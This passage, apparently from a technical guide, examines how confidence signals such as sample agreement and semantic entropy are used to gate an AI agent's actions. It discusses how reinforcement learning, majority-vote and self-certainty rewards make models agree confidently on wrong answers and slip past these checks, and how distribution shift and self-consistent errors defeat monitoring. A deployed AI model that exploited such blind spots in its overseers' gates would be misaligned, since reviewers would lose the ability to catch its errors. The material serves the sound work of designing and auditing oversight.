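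| Belief in the better answer | Agreement after training (λ = 0.1) | Chance that five samples all match, before | Chance that five samples all match, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.917 | 9% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 17% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.99996 | 59% | 99.98% |

In the middle row, only about one sample in 128 now differs from the rest. A gate would need hundreds of samples to reliably tell these cases apart from those in the last row.

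In an equal mix of cases with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9, a filter that requires five matching samples allows 34% of cases before training, and 14% of those are wrong. After training, it allows 82%, and 22% of those are wrong. Allowing only the 0.9 cases would lower the error rate to 10%, but no cut-off on five samples can separate them from the 0.6 cases.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured how the ranking changes in practice. They trained instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then computed semantic entropy from 16 sampled answers to each test question. Across HotpotQA and three other question sets, the average AUROC of semantic entropy went from 0.747 to 0.767 for Llama, from 0.788 to 0.782 for Qwen and from 0.743 to 0.748 for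 Mistral. Average calibration error hardly changed either.

The averages combine gains and losses on individual datasets. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, which it had trained on, but fell from 0.74 to 0.70 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. All three models had already gone through post-training, so the results show only the effect of one further, fairly short round of reinforcement learning.

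### One temperature for every question

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested an early model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They found that dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on three different evaluations.

The card example suggests why a single temperature can work. At a temperature of 5.5, the sharpened probabilities of 0.917, 0.992 and 0.99996 become 0.61, 0.71 and 0.86, close to the original beliefs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best temperature differs slightly between cases, but one value works well for all of them.

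This repair is harder to apply to an agent. The 2022 questions had single-letter answers, so the temperature affected only the choice between letters. An agent's choice often depends on the reasoning it writes first, and a temperature of 2.5 would add randomness to every word of that reasoning. Many leading closed models also don't accept a custom temperature. Kadavath and colleagues described their test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't fix.

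### Instruction tuning as a rival culprit

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attributed the harm to a different stage of training, instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses. In LLaMA-7B, instruction tuning generally increased calibration error, and more passes over the examples usually increased it further. Subsequent RLHF caused no significant further increase.

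Two features of the experiment may have made RLHF look less harmful to calibration than it is. The researchers applied it to a model whose calibration had already been damaged the most by full training on Alpaca, a set of examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 starting tasks. They also ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. LoRA limited the damage from instruction tuning in their results, so it may have limited the damage from RLHF too.

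The finding about instruction tuning seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison, where the instruction-tuned model stayed fairly well calibrated. The choice of training examples may explain this. Zhu and colleagues found that a more varied set, written by volunteers, harmed calibration less than Alpaca did. Calibration depends on the model having the lowest possible loss on new questions, and repeated training on a small, uniform set can raise that loss through overfitting. The two experiments also measured different things. Zhu and colleagues measured the model's confidence in single tokens, such as the next word of a text or the letter of an answer, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between whole answers.

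Evidence on the newest closed models is less direct, because their developers don't release the base versions for comparison. In Mehta's experiment, about 12% of the unanimous answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were wrong. Sharpened probabilities would explain this, but so would falsehoods the models learned from text before post-training. The more recent tests of open models are consistent with the derivation. Many of the instruct models in the 2025 experiments were overconfident, but semantic entropy still ranked errors moderately well in the ones that Yu and colleagues trained.

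### Rewarding agreement itself

Some developers train models on questions without known answers by rewarding agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers each question several times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and every sample that matches it gets a reward of 1. This is called a majority-vote reward, and training with it on the test questions themselves is called test-time reinforcement learning.

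Under such a reward, a wrong answer that gets the most votes scores as high as a right one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. It would receive the full reward each time, and an agreement filter would let every answer through.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked both agreement and accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. Agreement rose much faster with the majority-vote reward than with the true answers as labels. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The final scores were:

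| Test | Before training | Majority-vote reward | True answers as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The last column is an upper bound because it comes from training on the answers to the test questions. The middle column matters more for a gate. With agreement at its maximum and an AIME score of 22%, the model must have given the same wrong answer in nearly every sample on most of the problems. An agreement filter would have been useless for catching those errors, even though the model had become three times as accurate.

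Longer training can also reverse the gains in accuracy. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several small Qwen and Llama models with this reward. Only versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics improved steadily. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output.

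The same researchers tried rewarding self-certainty, a measure of how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, and performance collapsed in every setting. This reward directly pushes the model to concentrate its token probabilities, which lowers token entropy, so a gate based on token entropy would register growing confidence as the model got worse.

The outcome also depends on what a model has already learned. The standard instruct version of Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from majority-vote rewards. The base version improved with the same rewards after researchers trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with the reasoning written out.

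### How a wrong majority locks in

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses which answer wins under a majority-vote reward. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong one with probability 0.6, the right answer wins the vote in a group of eight samples about 29% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins. The first few groups can therefore push the model towards either answer.

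In the simplest version of their analysis, each answer has its own logit, and one training step changes it by the step size times

(share of samples with this answer) × (1 if it is the majority answer, otherwise 0, minus the majority's share)

If eight samples split 5–3, the majority answer has a share of 0.625. The majority answer's logit rises by 0.234 times the step size, and the other answer's falls by the same amount. The majority answer is then more likely to win the next vote. Once all eight samples agree, the change is zero, so training doesn't move the model away from that answer.

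When two answers start close together, the chance that the one behind ends up winning is approximately

P = Φᶜ( gap / (σ√η) )

Here the gap is the difference between their starting logits, η is the step size, σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. In a simulated question with ten options and two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By this formula, training with a quarter of the step size would cut that to about 15%.

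In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update to one answer also changes the others. This can favour an answer that starts slightly behind. A version of the formula that ignored this effect predicted outcomes so badly that the researchers had to multiply its step size by 12 to 40.

The researchers tested the fuller version on three models that answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A question counted as locked once one answer reached a probability of 95%. Predictions made before training identified the winning answers better than a logistic model refitted on the actual outcomes. Among 1,792 locked questions in the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, no other answer ever overtook the winner. The analysis covers only single-token answers, so it may not apply directly to long reasoning or tool calls.

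If the runner-up answer had a 30% chance of winning, the final agreement of 95% or more is partly due to luck in the early votes. Retraining the model with different random samples could produce equally strong agreement on the runner-up. Taking more samples from the same trained model can't reveal this, but comparing it with a separately trained copy might.

Majority-vote rewards can still improve a model's accuracy. According to Hwang and colleagues, an analysis by Wilson and colleagues (2026) explains why these rewards track rewards based on the correct answers. Each training step combines many questions, and errors that differ between questions tend to cancel out in the combined update. Sound methods presumably recur across questions, so their effects add up. This would explain how the scores in the table above could rise so much without labels. The cancelling improves average performance,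 but it doesn't stop the model from locking into wrong answers on individual questions.

### Keeping some disagreement

Yang and colleagues tried to slow this loss of variety by giving less weight to questions whose samples contained very few distinct answers. Together with a more careful way of choosing the majority answer, this raised the AMC score from 52.3% to as much as 57.2%, but the AIME score only from 22.1% to 23.5%.

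Zhang, Yao and colleagues based the model's reward on whether the intermediate steps of a solution already point towards its final answer, as the steps of correct solutions tended to do from early on. A bonus encourages varied attempts. Trained this way without any labels, Llama-3.2-3B reached 51.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51.8% after training on true answers. These gains in accuracy don't show whether disagreement between samples became a better sign of error.

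A designer who can't retrain the model can vary the question instead. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked each trivia question in six different wordings, drew one answer to each, and pooled them. Compared with sampling the original question six times, this made uncertainty a better predictor of errors without reducing accuracy. A gate could reword a customer's request before resampling the agent's action. Rewording adds variety even where a provider fixes the temperature, but if training has made the model strongly favor one answer, it may give that answer to every wording.

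### Rewarding right answers for agreeing and wrong ones for differing

The most direct repair is to change the reward so that agreement becomes informative again. A reward for correctness alone gives every wrong sample zero, whether the wrong answers match each other or not. Yu and colleagues add a second term in a method they call Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR). The model answers each training question eight times, and each sample earns

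Q + λ × [Q × a + (1 − Q) × (1 − a)]

Q is 1 if the sample is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term a is the share of the other seven samples that give the same answer, and λ now sets the weight of the second term. The reward is higher when more of the other samples agree with a right answer or fewer agree with a wrong one.

Suppose three of the eight samples are right and λ is 1. Each right sample agrees with two of the other seven and earns 1 + 2/7, or 1.29. If the five wrong samples all give the same answer, each earns 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. If they all differ, each earns 1.00. Right answers still earn the most, but wrong answers earn more when they differ from one another.

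The weight λ starts at 0.8 so that accuracy can improve first, then rises to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, if one of eight samples is right and the seven wrong ones all differ, the right one gets a reward of 1.0 and each wrong one gets 1.2, so on very hard questions the reward would favour wrong answers. Training with the second term alone reduced accuracy on HotpotQA to about 3% within 2,000 examples.

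The table gives averages over HotpotQA, the only set used in training, and the three other sets of questions. The confidence score is exp(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy, so it equals 1 when all the samples agree.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Correctness reward only | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ECE | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
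| | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | ECE | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

Average accuracy was within two percentage points of that with the correctness reward alone. The improvement also held for four other ways of computing uncertainty from the samples, none of which was used in training. CSR did better in 23 of 24 comparisons with both alternatives.

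CSR also reduced the number of samples needed. Before CSR, Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69 with eight samples and 0.74 with 32. After CSR, it was about 0.90 with eight. This would help a gate that has to resample an agent's action while a customer waits.

Part of the gain in AUROC may come from how the researchers labelled the questions. They counted a question as right if at least half of its 16 samples were right, so a question is automatically wrong when no single answer makes up half the samples. CSR trains the model to scatter its wrong answers. The figures therefore show how well entropy predicts that fewer than half the samples are right. The designer of a gate on one proposed action would want to know how well entropy predicts an error in that action.

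Two rival methods reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. RLCR combines a reward for correctness with a penalty based on the Brier score, and Rewarding Doubt (RD) scores only the stated confidence. In the same experiments, RLCR reduced average calibration error but worsened the ranking for all three models, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.70. RD's AUROCs were higher, from 0.76 to 0.80, though the Mistral model trained with it declined to answer about a third of the HotpotQA questions. The comparison slightly favours CSR because it used 16 samples per question, while the other two methods used a single answer.

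To use CSR, a developer needs labelled questions and must be able to retrain the model, which most designers who build on closed models can't do. CSR also needs a way to tell whether two answers match. When Yu and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple count of shared words, calibration stayed about the same, but the average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06, with the largest loss on questions with full-sentence answers. Refund calls might be easier to compare. But the experiments covered only short answers to factual questions, so it is unclear whether CSR would help an agent that takes a sequence of many actions.

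## When tasks, users or tools change

A cut-off chosen using last year's refunds has a known error rate only if this year's refunds resemble them. If they don't, three things can go wrong, and they need different fixes.

A change in tasks, users or tools can make an uncertainty signal worse at ranking wrong decisions above right ones. Suppose a refund agent starts handling warranty claims and is as certain of its wrong decisions there as of its right ones. The signal's AUROC on those claims is 0.5, so no cut-off will separate the errors, and the designer needs a different signal.

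Confidence scores can also change without changing the ranking of actions. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 900 had a confidence of 0.99 and 100 had 0.90, and the gate required 0.95. If a model update raises 0.99 to 0.997 and 0.90 to 0.97, the AUROC stays at 0.763. But the gate now allows all 1,000 actions, and the error rate among allowed actions rises from 2.2% to 5%. Raising the cut-off to 0.98 blocks the same 100 actions as before and returns the error rate to 2.2%.

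Or the mix of cases can change while the gate works exactly as before on each type:

| Allowed actions | Error rate | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 1% | 800, of which 8 wrong | 400, of which 4 wrong |
| Disputed returns | 6% | 200, of which 12 wrong | 600, of which 36 wrong |
| All | | 1,000, of which 20 wrong (2%) | 1,000, of which 40 wrong (4%) |

The overall error rate doubles although neither type of return has become riskier. A designer who knows the two error rates can predict the 4% by counting the new cases, without labelling any of them. Diagnosing the other two problems usually requires new labels, and real changes often cause several problems at once.

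### A harder mix of exam questions

Salem and colleagues deliberately changed the mix of easy and hard questions between calibration and testing. They tested three small open-weight models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on multiple-choice science questions from ARC Challenge. The cut-off was meant to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. The calibration questions were split equally between easy, medium and hard. In the shifted test, half were hard and only about a sixth were easy. The table covers 500 random splits of the questions.

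| Model | Average error rate, no shift | Average error rate, harder mix | Trials above 10%, no shift | Trials above 10%, harder mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 9.9% | 11% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 8.6% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 9% | 15% |

Even for Qwen, the average error rate stayed just under the 10% limit. But the shift used up the safety margin, so ordinary variation between trials pushed the rate over the limit about half the time.

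Salem and colleagues describe the 47% as a failure to meet the limit within each group, but in their table it refers to the overall error rate. The results for individual groups were worse. In the worst difficulty group, the error rate exceeded 10% in 70 to 96% of trials, across tests with and without the shift.

Giving each difficulty level its own cut-off reduced overall violations to zero for Qwen and Llama and to 11% for Gemma. Much of the benefit of separate cut-offs seems to come from answering fewer questions. The researchers' full method also uses separate cut-offs, and a single cut-off strict enough to match its coverage protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons. However, the researchers had to look at the test scores to find that single cut-off.

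The "hard" questions in this experiment were those the model itself was uncertain about, which could have exaggerated the effect. When difficulty was based on another model's uncertainty instead, the single cut-off still exceeded the limit in 31 to 39% of trials.

### Moving a cut-off to new questions or a new prompt

A cut-off set on hard cases tends to be safe but useless on easy ones. Salem and colleagues found that a cut-off set on hard ARC questions blocked every answer to easy ones, even though the model would have got only 0.8% of them wrong. Using a cut-off set on easy cases for hard ones is dangerous because it can let wrong answers through. When difficulty was defined by another model's scores, a cut-off set on easy questions let Qwen answer some of the hard ones, and 23% of those answers were wrong.

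Moving between question sets gave mixed results. With a cut-off from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, Llama answered 29% of ARC questions, compared with 70% when the cut-off came from ARC itself. Qwen and Gemma answered none. New labels from ARC soon solved Llama's problem:

| Labelled ARC questions | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage for Llama | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |

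Twenty-five labels could not have been enough, since it takes 29 answers without an error to support a limit of 10% at 95% confidence.

When the researchers transferred the cut-off between two sets of open-ended questions, NQ Open and TriviaQA, it allowed nothing through, however many TriviaQA labels they added. A cut-off based only on TriviaQA labels failed too, so the more likely explanation is that these small models made too many errors on TriviaQA, or ranked them too poorly, to meet a 10% limit. The researchers conclude instead that the two sets are incompatible for transfer.

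Changing the prompt can do as much harm as changing the questions. When the researchers asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old cut-off, 20% of its answers were wrong, twice the limit. A new cut-off lowered the error rate to 6.7% but also reduced coverage from 67% to 36%. Wording the prompt formally made almost no difference.

Salem and colleagues attribute the problem to higher uncertainty scores under the reasoning prompt. Higher scores alone would have made the old cut-off reject more answers and left the remaining ones safer. Coverage did fall, from 87% to 67%, but the error rate nearly tripled, so either the model was making more mistakes or its scores had become worse at identifying them.

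### Agreement across languages and subjects

Agreement between samples held up better in an experiment in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026). The method learns from agreement, without answers marked right or wrong. The model answers each calibration question twice, and a small classifier learns to predict from the model's hidden state whether the two answers will match. The method then adjusts these predictions to the rate of matches observed in a second set of pairs. Once calibrated, it needs only one answer per question.

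The study tested nine open-weight reasoning models on mathematics and six of them on factual questions. The table gives the average calibration error when the calibration and test questions came from the same set and when they came from different sets.

| Signal | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | Factual questions, same set | Factual questions, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
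| Token probability, adjusted to match agreement | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned prediction of agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 new samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Relying on an old calibration is risky. Adjusting token probabilities more than halved the error on familiar mathematics but made calibration worse on the other set.

Direct agreement hardly changes between the columns because it uses no calibration data. The researchers also calibrated on some languages and tested on others, using mathematics problems in eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Russian. Direct agreement had the lowest error of these signals, at 0.045, compared with 0.076 for the learned prediction and 0.135 for unadjusted token probability.

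Even so, a given level of agreement doesn't indicate the same accuracy on every subject. The calibration error of agreement was about four times as high on factual questions as on mathematics. For the Qwen models, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 on one set of factual questions to 0.90 on the multilingual problems. A gate with a fixed agreement cut-off would therefore have different error rates on different subjects. Drawing 100 samples for every action would also be too expensive for most agents.

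Abbasli and colleagues report in their 2025 review that AUROC fell by 15 to 22% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, but the results in their tables are less consistent. From TriviaQA to Natural Questions, the AUROC of GPT-4o's sequence likelihood fell from 0.765 to 0.670, but Qwen2.5's rose from 0.547 to 0.617 and Mistral's from 0.621 to 0.633. Natural Questions is also the harder set, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of shift.

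Recalibration had equally uneven results there. Temperature scaling cut Qwen2.5's calibration error on Natural Questions from 0.539 to 0.016, but raised Llama 3.1's from 0.197 to 0.437. Neither model's AUROC changed.

### Signals that learn from labelled errors

A probe trained on right and wrong answers often detects errors better than token probabilities do on the kind of question it learned from. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to test how well that advantage holds on other kinds of questions. They scored each signal by how quickly errors disappeared as they removed the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a random one.

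On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe of the model's middle layer scored 0.63 when trained on questions from the same dataset as the test questions, and between 0.26 and 0.46 when trained on other datasets. Sequence probability, which needs no training, scored 0.57. Only one trained method beat sequence probability under any shift, and by just 0.02. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance, and the probe's score fell from 0.32 to at most 0.12 when it was trained on other datasets.

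Sequence probability isn't fitted to training data, so its score in this experiment couldn't fall because of a mismatch between training and test data. That makes it a safer default for unfamiliar tasks, but it may still rank errors better on some tasks than on others.

Retraining a probe for a new task may not take many labels. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that probes lost accuracy on new datasets, especially when the type of question changed. But 128 to 256 labelled answers from the new dataset were enough for useful performance.

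Fine-tuning a model can produce a learned signal that transfers better than one read from its frozen hidden states. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to predict whether answers were right. This ability transferred from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, while a probe on frozen hidden states did not transfer well. Training on a thousand graded examples worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Designers can use this approach only if they can fine-tune a model, but it need not be the model that acts, since Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did.

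### New tools, interfaces, tasks and models

For an agent, any of four common changes can make old calibration cases unrepresentative.

**A new tool** changes what the agent relies on. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents overconfident, while a code interpreter, which shows whether the code ran, left their confidence closer to their accuracy. A refund agent that gains a search tool may trust a page that describes another shop's policy.

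**A changed interface** can change token scores without affecting the decision. The earlier fifty-token payment call with one doubtful digit had a length-normalised probability of 0.977. If a new format adds fifty predictable tokens at 0.99 each, the same call scores 0.983. A gate that requires 0.98 would then allow a payment it would previously have stopped.

**A longer task** tends to lower the minimum score and adds late steps, where stated confidence is often too high. **An updated model** can be more accurate and still break the gate if its training has made the samples agree more often. Small updates may be less of a problem. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a learned confidence model kept an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 when the researchers moved it between training stages of one model, but larger changes to that model's internal representations could make the confidence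 model less reliable.

Few experiments measure these effects directly on agents, and most of those test learned predictors. None of the experiments above sets an entropy or agreement cut-off on an agent's actions, then changes a tool or interface and counts the errors that get through.

The closest test is Cao's (2026) *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, which used 4,989 runs by ten coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Cao trained a classifier on nine agents' actions and tool results to predict whether a run would succeed, then applied it to the tenth agent. The classifier labeled a run successful once its confidence reached 0.95.

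Across all ten agents, about 95% of predicted successes were real, but only 78% of the 235 for GPT-5 mini were. A gate built on this predictor would have met its apparent standard on average but let through more than four times as many failures as expected from this one new agent. GPT-5 mini's lower overall success rate explained only part of the gap. Most agents caused no such problem. When Cao applied one predictor to two unfamiliar agents at a time, its calibration errors on predicted successes typically differed between the two by about two percentage points. GPT-5 mini's gap could not be checked on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, because the predictions for that agent never reached 0.95.

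In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), the calibration error of the average token probability in an agent's last step varied widely by task. It was 0.10 on the factual questions of SimpleQA, 0.42 on graduate-level science questions and 0.69 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. The AUROC fell from 0.70 to about 0.60. A calibrator trained on labelled runs from the hardest test reduced the calibration error there to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only to 0.64, so the new labels corrected the level of confidence without making the agent's errors much easier to find.

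### Noticing a shift in a running gate

The easiest way to notice a change is to check the gate's log. If nothing has changed, about a tenth of new actions should fall into each tenth of the calibration scores, and coverage should stay near its old level. A gate with 90% coverage that receives 2,000 proposed actions a week should allow about 1,800, give or take 27 in most weeks. The variation will be larger if many actions come from the same conversations. A week with 1,900 allowed actions deserves as much attention as one with 1,700, because an update that makes the agent overconfident raises coverage.

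Keeping these counts separately for each tool, language and type of request can reveal a change in the mix that doesn't show in the total. Salem and colleagues also recommend tracking how often each group gets an answer, since a gate can keep its error rate low by withholding answers from one group.

Some problems don't show up in logged scores. If the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the agent's instructions, the agent will approve the return of a 45-day-old purchase as confidently as before, and every score will look normal.

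To catch such errors, someone has to check a random sample of the actions the gate allowed. The stopped actions are already checked, and a fall in the share that are wrong is a useful sign that the ranking has deteriorated. But checking them doesn't reveal how many errors are getting through.

A small audit sample can easily miss a rise in errors. Suppose 2% of allowed actions are normally errors, and the team wants to know if that rate doubles. With 100 audits a month and an alarm at five errors, the team has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal month and only a 37% chance of detecting the doubling. With 500 audits and an alarm at 16 errors, the false alarm rate is about the same, but the chance of detection rises to 85%. At $4 a check, 500 audits cost $2,000 a month. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% equally well would take about 10,000 audits.

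Waiting for the statistics is therefore too slow when errors are rare but serious. The team can log the model, prompt and tool versions with every action, and send all affected actions to a person as soon as any version changes. Each review also gives the team a labelled case for testing the new cut-off. If the new gate would have allowed 299 of these actions and none was wrong, the team can resume automatic approval with an error limit of 1%, provided it fixed the cut-off before looking at the labels.

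## Errors the model repeats with confidence

A gate that measures agreement between samples gives a correct action and an error the same score if the agent chooses each one in every sample. Suppose an agent is handling refunds for two customers, and all ten samples for each refund choose a gift card. That is right for the first customer, who paid by gift card, but the second paid by credit card, and the agent has misunderstood the shop's policy.

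The same is true of any score that a gate computes only from the model's probabilities for the possible actions, such as entropy, agreement or the probability of the top action. If those probabilities are the same for a right action and a wrong one, the score is the same too. Every such pair ties, so the AUROC among these cases is 0.5.

Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of p more precise. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) proves a version of this for models that read charts. If a model makes a fixed error, rerunning it on the same chart cannot expose the error, whatever mix of errors the model is prone to. Changing the input can expose it, but only if the change interacts with the error. For example, if the gate reverses the order of the cards on a customer's record, an agent that always picks the first card will switch cards, but one that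 has misread the policy will still choose the gift card.

Entropy and agreement can catch errors that vary between samples, but not errors the model repeats across them. How much this limit matters in practice depends on how many errors the model repeats.

### Fifteen matching answers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error. For each wrong answer a model gave at temperature zero, they sampled fifteen more answers to the same question at 0.5, and they called the error self-consistent if all sixteen answers had the same meaning. They tested several signals on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set, with the range in brackets.

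| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| P(True) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

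Semantic entropy's result on repeated errors follows almost directly from its definition. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is at or near its minimum, so a right answer can only tie with the wrong one or look less certain. If the samples also all agree for 90% of right answers, the AUROC is 0.45, because each tie counts as half.

The other rows cover P(True), which is the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true, and probes of the model's hidden states. Both use more information than the spread of answers, and they still detect some repeated errors, though less well than errors that vary between samples.

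The low sampling temperature probably made some errors look more consistent than they were. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the chance that fifteen samples all give the first token is 83%. At a temperature of 1, that chance is only 21%.

### How often errors repeat

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors fell sharply as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors make up a larger share of the total in larger models.

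This can make a gate's signal worse as the model gets better. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors on 1,000 questions and a larger one makes 100, and 60 of each model's errors repeat across samples. The AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for repeated errors and for other errors, weighted by the number of each. With the averages from the table, semantic entropy would score about 0.80 for the small model and 0.63 for the larger one.

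Models make many confident errors on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed work by 53 students, who each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall but reached 80% agreement less often, and when it did, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time. On 28% of the questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried it.

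Ding found a similar pattern when testing Claude models on 48 questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates probably overestimate the errors most agents would make, because the questions are very hard, some of the official answers may be wrong, and asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step reduced its rate from 39% to 28%. In Mehta's agent runs, about 12% of unanimous answers from the three better models were wrong.

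### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model may repeat an error even though it can produce the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times and kept the questions that a model got right every time. They then added text to the prompt, ranging from an instruction to be accurate to a story about two students who only need to pass a test. With the added text, the models got 3 to 14% of the questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful it answered "Arctic fox".

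To count confident errors, the researchers set the certainty cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Realistic prompts caused errors on 4 to 11% of the questions the model could answer. Of those errors, 9 to 43% were above the cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Confident errors therefore affected at most about 5% of the questions the model could answer.

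The confident errors also recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, the low-entropy errors from two kinds of prompt overlapped by 13 to 27%, compared with 4 to 10% for random sets of errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) also found such errors in a 27-billion-parameter model, with certainty equal to or slightly higher than in the 9-billion-parameter version.

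These errors are a further reason to reword the request before resampling, though rewording would still miss the ones that recur across prompts.

### Common misconceptions

A model can learn popular but wrong answers from its training text. A refund agent, for example, might have learned that every shop must take back an unopened item. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions built around misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on these questions for Qwen2-7B and 0.55 to 0.60 across four models. Token entropy was no better than chance.

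P(True) also failed on misconceptions. For Qwen2-7B, it scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, but on TruthfulQA it scored only 0.48 in one comparison and 0.64 in another. A probe of the same model's hidden states scored 0.94, so those states seem to distinguish true answers from popular false ones.

However, Cho and colleagues tested the probes on right and wrong answers supplied with the questions, not on answers the model wrote. If they scored semantic entropy on the same pairs, the test was unfair to it, because it depends on the samples for a question and would be the same for both answers. The probes also transferred badly. Those trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on other question sets.

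### Errors that build on earlier errors

A model's uncertainty can fall after it makes a mistake, because later text only has to be consistent with what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this in long factual answers by Qwen3 models and checked each claim using Claude with web search. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely, although false claims were rarer overall.

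Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower, depending on the model, on false claims that came directly after an initial false claim than on the initial claim itself. It averaged 0.26 to 0.37 nats on the initial claims and 0.17 to 0.26 on the follow-on claims. There were also nearly four times as many follow-on claims (10,900 compared with 2,858).

These figures are average entropies for false claims, not AUROCs. True claims may also have lower entropy later in an answer, so the figures don't show how many errors a gate would miss. They still support the earlier advice to measure agreement when an agent first commits to a value.

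### What causes repeated errors

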